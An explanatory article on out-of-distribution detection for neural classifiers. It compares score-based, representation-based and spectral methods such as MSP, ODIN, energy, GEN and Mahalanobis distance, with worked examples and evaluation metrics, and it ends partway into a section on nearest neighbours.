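# Score-based, representation-based and spectral methods of out-of-distribution detection compared

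## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that do not come from the same distribution as a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID). Most models are built on the assumption that every future input will resemble the training data, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption. Real users soon break it, as in the survey's example of a food classifier that receives selfies and, without a detector, labels each one as a dish. The survey dates the term "OOD detection" to 2017, and most of the research since then concerns image classifiers.

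### From an image to a label

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs and is then shown an airplane. All layers but the last turn the image's pixels into features, a vector of often one or two thousand numbers. The last layer turns the features into logits, one number per class, each a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

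Suppose the airplane gets a logit of 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The exponentials are about 148.4 and 2.7, so the output is "cat" with a probability of 98%. The classifier can't answer "neither", because the probabilities must add up to 1 over the classes in the training data and it picks the class with the largest one. Logits of −1 and −5 would give the same 98%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, not their overall level.

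Training teaches the network to separate cats from dogs but does not require it to learn what distinguishes both from aircraft. Li and colleagues point out that if an airplane happens to share some of the features that separate the two animals, the network may confidently label it as one of them, although it looks like neither.

A classifier can be highly confident about a meaningless input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, which gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

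Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear (plus a constant) inside each. If almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger number, it eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the logits grow in proportion to the multiplier, as does the gap between the largest and the rest, so the top probability approaches 1. The proof assumes only that no two classes have identical weights within a region. The result does not apply directly to images, since pixel values have an upper limit, but it rules out any general guarantee that confidence falls as inputs become less like the training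 data.

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) compare the classifier's forced label to a hallucination, which is a fluent but false or unsupported answer from a language model. They treat detecting either one as a matter of measuring the model's uncertainty.

### The detection rule and the kinds of shift

An OOD detector computes a number for each input and compares it with a threshold. Depending on the result, the detector either passes the input, leaving the classifier's label in place, or flags it as OOD. Designers decide how to handle flagged inputs, for example by referring them to a human or withholding the prediction. Some researchers let a high number mean ID, as Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) do in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, and others let it mean OOD. Flipping the sign converts one convention into the other.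 Choosing the threshold requires no OOD data. In evaluations, researchers typically set it so that 95% of ID inputs pass, as Müller and Hein (2025) describe in *Mahalanobis++*.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work and supplied one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image classifiers. Under their definition, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability falls on input-label pairs that have practically no probability under the training distribution. A car is OOD for a data set of animals because no car image labelled "car" ever occurs in it. An odd-looking dog is ID, however rare, as long as the training distribution could have produced it.

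Between training and use, data can undergo semantic shift, where new classes appear, or covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates the difference with driving. A system that has not learned what a bicycle is faces semantic shift when it encounters one, while a system trained on daytime footage faces covariate shift at night.

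Most work on OOD detection targets only semantic shift, because people usually want a classifier to cope with covariate shift. The classifier should still recognise a dog in a blurry photo, for example, and a detector that flags every such photo gets in the way. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where designers may prefer to reject anything that departs from the training data. Standard tests tend not to reveal this conflict, because their ID images come from the same source as the training images. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled images of known classes to the ID test images, every current method had significant trouble.

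OOD inputs are also divided into near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs, which hardly resemble them. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. They could not sort by meaning for ImageNet, because its 1,000 classes cover so much that almost anything resembles one of them. Instead, they grouped the OOD data sets by how well existing detectors did on each. On ImageNet, "near" therefore means "hard for detectors", so the finding that detectors do worse on near-OOD images is partly a result of how the data sets were grouped.

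A post-hoc detector works on a trained model without retraining it. Other methods change the training itself, for instance by showing the network examples of OOD images and penalising confident answers to them. Müller and Hein point out that post-hoc detectors are more practical because the best models have often learned from huge data sets, some of them not public, so few users could repeat the training. Many post-hoc detectors still need statistics from the training set, and some have settings that researchers tune on sample OOD images. If those samples resemble the test images, the tuning can make a method look better than it is, so Zhang and colleagues keep the classes in the tuning images separate from those in the test images.

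### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is one of the two most common measures in the literature. It is the chance that a detector gives a random OOD input a higher suspicion score than a random ID input. Suppose five ID images get scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four OOD images get 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The OOD image has the higher score in 18 of the 20 possible pairs of one ID and one OOD image (all except 0.5 and 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 18/20, or 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

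Only the order of the scores matters, so high confidence on noise is less of a problem than it seems. The digit classifier that gave noise an average confidence of 91% usually gave real digits even higher values, and Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.90 for telling the two apart by the top softmax probability alone.

FPR95 is the percentage of OOD inputs that wrongly pass the detector when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass. Lower is better. For example, given 20 ID images and 20 OOD images, the threshold lets 19 of the ID images through. If 7 of the OOD images also get through, FPR95 is 35%.

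A detector can look much better by AUROC than by FPR95, and when AUROC is near its maximum, a small gain in it can accompany a large drop in FPR95. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports both measures for the top softmax probability of a CIFAR-10 classifier, with crops of Tiny ImageNet photographs as the OOD images. The AUROC was 0.953, but FPR95 was 34.7%, so more than a third of the OOD images passed as normal. The paper's own detector, ODIN, raised the AUROC by 0.038 to 0.991 and cut FPR95 to 4.3%.

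FPR95 values from different papers are not always comparable, because papers differ on which inputs count as positive. Liang and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, as do *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error. FPR95 is then the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two versions use different thresholds, and neither can be calculated from the other without the full set of scores. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

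### When OOD inputs are rare

Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, though in use this strongly affects what share of a detector's alarms are correct. Suppose a detector has an FPR95 of 35%, about what Liang and colleagues measured for the softmax baseline, and receives 10,000 inputs, 100 of them OOD. It catches 65 of the OOD inputs and misses 35. Its threshold passes 95% of the 9,900 ID inputs and wrongly flags the other 5%, or 495 inputs. Of the 560 alarms in total, 65 are correct, or about 12%.

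A better detector hardly changes this. With an FPR95 of 4.3%, it would catch about 96 of the 100 OOD inputs, and about 16% of its alarms would be right. Even an FPR95 of zero would give only 17%, because passing 95% of ID inputs still leaves 495 false alarms. Moving the threshold to pass 99.9% of ID inputs would cut the false alarms to about ten. The detector's usefulness would then depend on how many OOD inputs it still catches at that threshold, which FPR95 does not measure.

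The same detector looks far better on a typical test set. If half of the inputs were OOD, 93% of its alarms would be right. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* uses one OOD input for every five ID inputs, and at that ratio 72% of the alarms would be right.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a real case of this, with one detector tested on three pools of data. In two of the pools, the target made up 100% and 82% of the items, and the detector's precision (the share of its alarms that were right) averaged 0.955. In the third, the target made up 10.5% of the items, and precision fell to 0.183. The calculation above, using that pool's base rate, gives a predicted precision of 0.177.

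A third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, does depend on the base rate, which is why Hendrycks and Gimpel recommend it alongside AUROC. However, it reflects the base rate of the test set. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, warns that having many OOD images in a test raises precision for the OOD class, whereas such images are rare in clinics. Krumpl and colleagues treat the share of OOD inputs in deployment as unknown, which is probably the honest position. Without knowing that share, a user can't work out from a benchmark figure how many alarms to believe.

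### Three sources of signal

Post-hoc detectors fall into three families according to where they get their signal. A score-based method computes its score from the logits or the softmax probabilities; the simplest example is the top softmax probability. A representation-based method uses the input's features, which the network computes before the logits, and compares them with the features of the training data or with the classifier's weights. The best-known example uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from a mean in units of the data's spread in each direction.

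A spectral or statistical method uses either the singular values or eigenvalues of a matrix of activations, or a statistical test on activations or scores. Singular values and eigenvalues describe how strongly the matrix stretches or varies along each of its main directions. In *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, a master's thesis that uses the same three families, Ettori (2026) explains the idea behind spectral methods: an unfamiliar input may create spurious correlations among the activations, which show up as unusually large eigenvalues.

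Whether a detector catches the airplane can depend on the signal it uses. The top softmax probability is 98%, so a detector that uses it will very likely accept the airplane as a cat. A representation-based detector may still flag it if the airplane's features lie far from those of every cat and dog in the training set, but nothing guarantees that they do. Li and colleagues object more generally that an input can come from a different distribution without having uncertain logits or unusual features. They argue that logits reflect only uncertainty about which known label to assign, and distances reflect only how unusual the features are.

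The borders between the families are a matter of convention. Ettori classes the Mahalanobis method as score-based, while Li and colleagues class it as feature-based. Under the division by signal, it is representation-based because its signal comes from features. Yang and colleagues cite it under output-based, density-based and distance-based methods. Krumpl and colleagues call any method "score-based" if it uses outputs or internal activations to assign a number to an input, which includes the Mahalanobis method. They then sort their 21 detectors into five groups by the information used, including one group for hybrids that combine features with outputs.

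The spectral family also lacks a clear boundary. Ettori classifies RankFeat, a detector that removes the strongest component from the features, as a spectral method. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists it under "feature shaping", alongside methods that clip or rescale activations without computing singular values.

The word "score" causes some of the confusion, because most detectors produce a single number, whichever family they belong to. A Mahalanobis distance is a score in this sense, and so is the size of an eigenvalue. The term "score-based" is useful only as a label for where the number comes from. Because these detectors all produce a single number, AUROC and FPR95 apply to every one of them.

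## Scores computed from the classifier's output

The simplest post-hoc detectors need only the classifier's output for the input being tested. The best known are maximum softmax probability, ODIN, maximum logit, energy and generalized entropy. In the formulas below, zᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ is its softmax probability.

### Maximum softmax probability and ODIN

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest pᵢ. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for detecting both OOD inputs and ID inputs that the classifier labels wrongly. A low value suggests one or the other. The two goals can conflict, because a detector that flags likely mistakes will also flag difficult ID images.

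MSP's detection performance can vary a lot between networks that differ only in their random starting point. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With the usual training loss, MSP's AUROC averaged 0.882, with a standard deviation of 0.032 between runs. In some runs, the network gave highly confident labels to digits that look like none of its ten classes.

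ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues, also uses the top probability but makes two changes before computing it. The first is to divide every logit by a temperature T:

S(x; T) = maxᵢ exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Training uses a temperature of T = 1. Liang and colleagues used T = 1,000 to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from Tiny ImageNet crops. This makes all the probabilities nearly equal but can change how images rank by top probability. Suppose a photo of a dog gets logits of 6 for "dog", 1.7 for "cat" and −4 for "truck", while an unfamiliar image gets 6, 1 and 1. At T = 1, both have a top probability of about 0.987, but the unfamiliar image's is higher by about 0.0001. At T = 1,000, the dog photo's is higher, at 0.3349 compared with 0.3344.

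The order changes because at T = 1 the closest rival class has the most influence on the top probability. At a high temperature, the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 7.15 for the dog and 5 for the unfamiliar image. Liang and colleagues found that the lower logits of ID images tend to be more spread out than those of OOD images. They think this is because some classes share features and others don't. In CIFAR-10, for example, dogs look like cats but not like trucks. Raising T above about 100 brought little further gain.

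The second change is to the image itself:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log S(x; T))

ODIN shifts each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the top probability. It then runs the altered image through the network and uses the new top probability as the score. The logarithm of the score rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. When an ID and an OOD image start with the same score, the ID image tends to have larger gradients, so its score rises more. If ε is too large, this approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse.

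ODIN's weak point is how its settings are chosen. For each OOD data set, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images and chose, from ten temperatures and 21 values of ε, the pair that gave the lowest FPR95 on those images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this produces a separate ε for every OOD data set in the benchmark. A deployed detector has to use one setting for every input. *Generalized ODIN* proposes a search that needs no OOD data. Liang and colleagues reported, however, that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little.

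ODIN also adds little when the OOD images closely resemble the training classes. When Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD, ODIN lowered FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%. With Tiny ImageNet crops as the OOD images, it lowered FPR95 for the same network from 72.9% to 22.7%.

### Maximum logit and energy

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. For example, if a three-class classifier outputs logits (6, 1, 1) for one input and (2, −3, −3) for another, both inputs have an MSP of 0.987 because the gaps between their logits are the same. Their MSPs stay equal at any temperature. But the second input's logits are all lower by 4, which may mean that its features match no class strongly.

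The maximum logit, maxᵢ zᵢ, keeps this information. It is 6 for the first input and 2 for the second. According to *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026), earlier work showed that maximum logit consistently beats MSP on large, difficult data sets. Li and colleagues got more mixed results when they tested 14 ImageNet models. When the OOD images were textures, maximum logit had a lower FPR95 than MSP for every model. On ImageNet-OOD, whose classes don't overlap in meaning with ImageNet's 1,000, it did worse than MSP for all four ResNets. For ResNet-50, its FPR95 was 80.4%, against 77.4% for MSP.

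Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all the logits and keeps their level:

E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ/T)

Low energy indicates an ID input. With T = 1, the exponentials of the logits (6, 1, 1) add up to about 408.9. The logarithm of that sum is 6.01, so the energy is −6.01. For (2, −3, −3), the energy is −2.01.

At T = 1, the logarithm of MSP equals the energy plus the maximum logit. In the example, −6.013 + 6 = −0.013, which is the logarithm of 0.987, and −2.013 + 2 gives the same result. ID inputs tend to have low energy and a high maximum logit, so adding the two cancels part of the signal. Liu, Owens and colleagues show this with a CIFAR-10 photo and an SVHN digit, which had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

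"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" also gives a theoretical reason to prefer energy, arguing that it tracks how probable an input is under the training distribution. The standard training loss raises the logit of the correct class for each training image and lowers the others, and the paper concludes that this lowers the energy of ID data overall. But adding 10 to every logit of an image lowers its energy by 10 and leaves its probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The loss doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits, which energy measures, so whether energy is lower for ID inputs has to be tested by experiment.

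"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" reports that the energy score usually outperformed MSP. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on six OOD data sets, switching from MSP to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and fell on two of the six sets. On textures, energy improved FPR95, which tests a single threshold, but its overall ranking was worse, with AUROC falling from 0.885 to 0.852.

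Unlike ODIN, the energy score works best without a high temperature. Liu, Owens and colleagues tried values up to 1,000 and found that larger ones made ID and OOD inputs harder to tell apart. This is expected, since at a very high temperature the energy depends only on the average logit, and the largest logit has no more influence than the others. They recommend T = 1, so there is no temperature to tune.

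### Generalized entropy

Maximum logit and energy require the logits, but many commercial classifiers return only probabilities. The energy can't be recovered from the probabilities because softmax removes the overall level of the logits. One alternative to MSP is the Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which uses every probability and is highest when they are all equal. However, *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) found that entropy is not significantly better than MSP for ordinary, overconfident networks. Their probabilities are so close to 1 and 0 that the differences between them barely affect the entropy.

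Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, designed a more sensitive version, the generalized entropy:

G(p) = Σ pᵢ^γ (1 − pᵢ)^γ, summed over the M most probable classes

The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1. The original paper proposes 0.1, according to deel-ai's software library documentation, *Generalized Entropy*. A large sum indicates an OOD input, and the paper negates the sum so that high scores indicate ID inputs.

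A small γ greatly increases the weight of small probabilities. In the Shannon entropy, a class with probability 0.001 contributes about 0.007, one-fiftieth of what a class with probability 0.5 contributes. In GEN with γ = 0.1, the same two classes contribute 0.50 and 0.87. A slight departure from complete certainty therefore changes the score noticeably.

Because of the same sensitivity, the sum has to leave out the least probable classes. Suppose 900 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have a probability of 0.00001 each, less than 1% in total. Together they would add about 285 to the sum, while no single class can add more than 0.87. Random variation among these probabilities would then determine which images appear out-of-distribution.

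Liu, Lochman and Zach report a higher AUROC for GEN than for energy on all four OOD data sets they plot for Swin, an ImageNet classifier. On textures, for example, GEN's AUROC was 0.894 and energy's was 0.828. GEN also had a lower FPR95 on three of the four data sets, but a higher one on ImageNet-O (54.0% against 45.9%), a set of natural images that tend to fool ImageNet classifiers.

The table below applies each score to the two inputs above and to a third one, for which two classes tie.

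| Score | Suspicious when | (6, 1, 1) | (2, −3, −3) | (6, 6, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | low | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.498 |
| ODIN, T = 1,000, image unaltered | low | 0.3344 | 0.3344 | 0.3339 |
| Maximum logit | low | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Energy, T = 1 | high | −6.01 | −2.01 | −6.70 |
| GEN, γ = 0.1, all classes | high | 1.86 | 1.86 | 2.31 |

MSP, ODIN and GEN rate the tied input as the most suspicious of the three, and energy rates it as the least. If the tied classes are "desk" and "computer" and the photo shows both, the energy score's rating is correct.

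### Changing the activations first

Some detectors alter the network's features before computing a score from the output. ReAct lowers every feature above a limit b to b, and the last layer computes the logits from these clipped features. ASH sets some activations to zero and rescales the rest, and the related method SCALE rescales features. Krumpl and colleagues note that these methods typically finish with an energy score. RankFeat removes the strongest component of the features and also typically finishes with an energy score.

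Clipping can help when an unfamiliar image strongly activates one unit. Suppose a class's logit is the first feature plus half of each of the other two. A familiar image with features (2, 3, 3) gets a logit of 5. An unfamiliar image with features (1, 2, 12) gets 8, so it looks more familiar than the first. Clipping the features at 3 changes the unfamiliar image's features to (1, 2, 3) and lowers its logit to 3.5, while the familiar image's logit stays at 5. The limit comes from training-set statistics, so ReAct needs some access to the training data.

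The example works only because the unfamiliar image had the abnormally large activation, which depends on the network. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet in different ways. ReAct, ASH and SCALE achieved their best or nearly best results on the model trained with the original recipe, which is the usual choice for developing and testing new detectors. Newer recipes change the activation patterns that these methods rely on, and the results then vary widely.

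*Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* analyses when changing the features improves detection. If no scores are tied, the change in AUROC equals the share of ID–OOD pairs that the feature change moves into the right order minus the share it moves into the wrong order. In the example above, clipping corrected one pair. Raising the scores of ID inputs does not improve detection if the scores of the OOD inputs next to them rise more.

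A small change to the score can only reverse the order of ID-OOD pairs whose scores were nearly equal. The paper proves that, under some smoothness conditions, the initial effect on AUROC is the density of such pairs multiplied by the average amount by which the ID input gains on the OOD input among them. The average gain over all pairs can have the opposite sign. The paper also proves that no change raises AUROC for every choice of ID and OOD distributions. A change that reverses the order of even two inputs lowers AUROC for some choice, and a change that reverses none leaves it the same.

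In the experiments, moving an input's features towards the class they already matched best raised AUROC from 0.718 to 0.729 on the ImageNet validation images. The same rule and number of steps lowered AUROC in all nine runs on three other data sets, for example from 0.894 to 0.880 on CIFAR-10. The best-matching class did not change in any of the 20,205 cases checked, so switching to a wrong class did not cause the drop.

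A separate experiment moved features slightly away from the nearest class. The average over the closest 5% of pairs correctly indicated whether AUROC would rise or fall in 14 of 15 runs, though AUROC changed by only about 0.002 at most when averaged over runs. The paper didn't test ReAct or ASH in these experiments, but the proof that no change helps everywhere applies to both methods, so a gain on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a gain on other OOD inputs.

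### Uncertainty about the label

Li and colleagues object that logits reflect only uncertainty about the label, and their objection applies to all scores computed from the classifier's output. They argue that detectors which treat label uncertainty as a sign of OOD inputs wrongly flag ambiguous ID inputs and accept OOD inputs that the classifier labels confidently.

Li and colleagues tested the first kind of failure on ImageNet photos to which human annotators had assigned several correct labels. These photos come from the training distribution, but the classifiers were much less certain about them than about other ID images. The detectors separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only around 0.6, not far above guessing. Energy had the same problem, although its formula does not penalise a tie, probably because real photos with several objects also produce lower logits, unlike the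 tie in the table.

Li and colleagues chose the ID images that should be hardest for these scores, so 0.6 is not typical of ImageNet as a whole. But the pattern also appears without such a selection. Averaged over the 56 networks of Krumpl and colleagues, the AUROC of MSP was 0.907 for separating OOD images from correctly classified ID images, and 0.677 for separating them from misclassified ones. The AUROC of a detector that compares features with those of the nearest training images dropped much less, from 0.891 to 0.840.

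The second kind of failure is high confidence on OOD inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and tested it on images of dogs. It labelled many of them "truck", and its confidence on dogs was nearly indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks, so no score based on that confidence could separate them. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet was also often very confident about pictures of striped textures, and every output-based score they tried performed close to chance on those pictures.

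Their widest test covered 14 ImageNet models and three OOD data sets: ImageNet-OOD, textures, and iNaturalist's plant and animal photos. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for maximum logit, energy and entropy. Results varied widely. For maximum logit, FPR95 ranged from 34% for the largest model on textures to 85% for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-OOD.

Li and colleagues found similar failures with text. They used a BART language model trained on sentence pairs from the Multi-NLI data set to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, all four scores had an FPR95 between 95.0% and 95.7%, no better than random guessing, which would give 95%. On QNLI, which comes from a question-answering data set, FPR95 is above 92% according to the paper's text, but 82.6% to 88.4% according to its table of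 results.

The SNLI result is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so the change is a covariate shift, under which people usually want the classifier to keep working. If BART labels the caption pairs correctly, its confidence is justified. QNLI has a different task and different labels, so a confident answer there is a failure. The detectors did slightly better than guessing on QNLI, but they still accepted more than four-fifths of the inputs.

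### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

Deep ensembles and Bayesian methods aim to measure uncertainty better. A deep ensemble trains several networks separately and averages their predictions, while a Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over the network's weights. Both allow the entropy of the averaged prediction to be split into two parts. The average entropy of the individual networks' predictions is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. The rest comes from disagreement between the networks and is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which weights are right.

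If two networks each give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 50%, all the uncertainty is aleatoric, as with a blurry photo that could show either animal. If one network is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", the averaged prediction is still 50% for each, but all the uncertainty is epistemic. Researchers have hoped that epistemic uncertainty would be high for OOD inputs and low for ambiguous ID ones.

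Li and colleagues reply that even epistemic uncertainty is about class labels. As a model sees more ID data, the range of plausible weights narrows, and with unlimited data only one set of weights remains plausible. Epistemic uncertainty would then be zero for every input, even though an airplane would still be OOD for a cat-and-dog classifier. They tested this with a Bayesian final layer that sorted a ResNet-18's features into airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, OOD detection worsened toward the level of an ordinary network with a single set of weights.

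The experiment suits the argument well because enough data can determine the weights of a single layer on fixed features. It is less clear that this happens in a full deep network, where many different sets of weights can fit the same ID data equally well and still give different predictions for an airplane. More photos of cats and dogs may not remove these differences. So the argument shows that epistemic uncertainty and OOD status are different, but not that ensembles stop helping in practice. An ensemble also does not help if all its networks learn the same shortcut and confidently classify a dog as a truck.

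### Why these scores remain in use

MSP, maximum logit, energy and GEN require only a little arithmetic on the classifier's output. ODIN is slower because it has to compute gradients and run the network a second time. None of the five needs statistics from the training set. MSP and GEN also work on black-box networks that return only probabilities, and Liu, Lochman and Zach designed GEN with commercial systems of this kind in mind.

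The simple scores also perform well compared with more elaborate ones. Despite their criticism, Li and colleagues describe MSP as "still highly competitive", even on more sophisticated benchmarks. They also find that output-based scores generally improve as models get better. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP had an FPR95 of 83.2% with a ResNet-18. With DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a much larger model pretrained on internet-scale data, the FPR95 was 56.2%, so MSP still misclassified more than half of the OOD images as in-distribution.

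For some uses, flagging ambiguous ID images is an advantage. A hospital that sends uncertain scans to a doctor wants to catch likely mistakes whether or not the scan is OOD. MSP is fairly good at this. In the study by Krumpl and colleagues, it separated correct from incorrect predictions on ID images with an AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.632 for the detector based on nearest training images. Ray and Srivastava cite work that found the same trade-off more widely. Many detectors that beat MSP on OOD inputs were worse at separating correct from incorrect predictions.

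## Distances and subspaces in the feature space

If a network has more features than classes, many different feature vectors produce the same logits. An input can therefore have ordinary logits and still have features unlike any in the training set. A representation-based detector needs some record of the training features to detect such inputs. The best-known detector of this kind stores one mean per class and a single covariance matrix.

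### The Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the detector. For an image x with feature vector f, it uses three quantities:

μ_c = the mean of f over the training images of class c

V = the mean of (f − μ_c)(f − μ_c)ᵀ over all training images, where c is each image's own class

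d_c(x) = (f − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The first two come from the training set. The third is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the new image to the mean of class c. The detector computes this distance for every class and uses the smallest value as the image's score, so an image is suspicious if it is far from even the nearest class.

Suppose there are two features, a class has its mean at (0, 0), and V is diag(4, 0.25). The features vary independently, with a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both an ordinary distance of 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is one standard deviation away, which is common for members of the class, and the second is four standard deviations away, which is very rare.

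All classes share one covariance matrix because there is too little data to estimate one for each. With 1,024 features, a covariance matrix has more than 500,000 distinct entries, and ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class.

The distance follows from a model in which the features of each class have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with its own mean and the shared covariance. The logarithm of the density is then −d_c/2 plus a constant, so the smallest distance corresponds to the highest density. Lee and colleagues justify the model by its link to softmax. Multiplying out d_c gives

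fᵀV⁻¹f − 2μ_cᵀV⁻¹f + μ_cᵀV⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the model computes class probabilities. For each class, the remaining terms form a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is how the last layer computes a logit. Gaussian features with a shared covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier. The reverse isn't necessarily true, and Lee and colleagues write only that the features of a trained network "might also follow" such a distribution.

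The term that cancels is useful for OOD detection because it measures how far the features are from the origin, in units of the spread. Softmax can't use it because it doesn't affect the choice between classes. The Mahalanobis distance keeps this term and can therefore flag an airplane that softmax confidently labels a cat.

As evidence for the Gaussian model, Lee and colleagues show that assigning each image to the nearest class mean is about as accurate as softmax. But this tests only which mean is nearest, and a detector also depends on how large the distance is.

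The good early detection results depended on two additions to the plain distance. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN as the OOD data, the plain distance had an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 67.5% for MSP and 13.5% for ODIN. With both additions, its FPR95 fell to 3.6%. The first addition shifts the pixels, as in ODIN, to bring the image closer to its nearest class mean. The second combines distances from several layers, with weights fitted on validation samples. According to Müller and Hein, researchers have since switched to using only the features just before the logits.

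### Subtracting a background distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, studied why the detector often fails on near-OOD inputs. The squared distance is the sum, over the main directions of V, of the squared deviation along each direction divided by the variance there. The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. Along the 120 directions with the largest variance, the OOD images were clearly farther out than the ID images. Along the remaining directions, the two groups deviated about equally, but these terms made up so much of the total that they hid the difference, and the AUROC was 0.750.

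One remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second distance d₀ from the smallest class distance d_c. d₀ uses one mean and one covariance matrix for the whole training set, ignoring class labels. Along a direction where the classes do not differ, the spread within a class equals the spread of the whole set, so that direction's contributions to the two distances cancel.

We can see this by adding a second class of the same size to the example above, with its mean at (8, 0). The overall mean is then (4, 0) and the overall covariance is diag(20, 0.25), because the gap between the classes adds 16 to the variance along the first axis.

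| Point | Smallest d_c | d₀ | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the first class mean | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (4, 0), midway between the classes | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 16.8 | −0.8 |

The plain distance ranks (0, 2) as the most suspicious point, while the relative distance gives it the same score as the first class mean. Ignoring the second feature is appropriate if it is the brightness of the background, but the relative distance will miss the input if that feature is the only sign that the input is unfamiliar.

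The relative distance raised AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811 in the CIFAR-100 experiment and from 0.531 to 0.690 for a classifier of bacterial DNA sequences. Its advantage over MSP was smaller, at less than 0.01 on CIFAR-100 and about 0.025 on the DNA data.

The gain was large for pretrained networks that had not been fine-tuned on the ID data. With a pretrained BERT language model on CLINC, a set of user requests to an assistant, AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning, the plain distance reached 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't help tell the classes apart, which leaves little for the subtraction to correct.

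The plain distance can become worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs even as the classifier becomes more accurate. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, the DNA classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 0.662 to 0.531. Detection with the relative distance improved along with the accuracy and then levelled off.

### Nearest neighbours

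The features of a single class may form several clusters. If half of the training images of a bird species show it in flight and half show it perched, the class mean may lie between the two clusters, where there are no training images. An OOD input at that point would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero.

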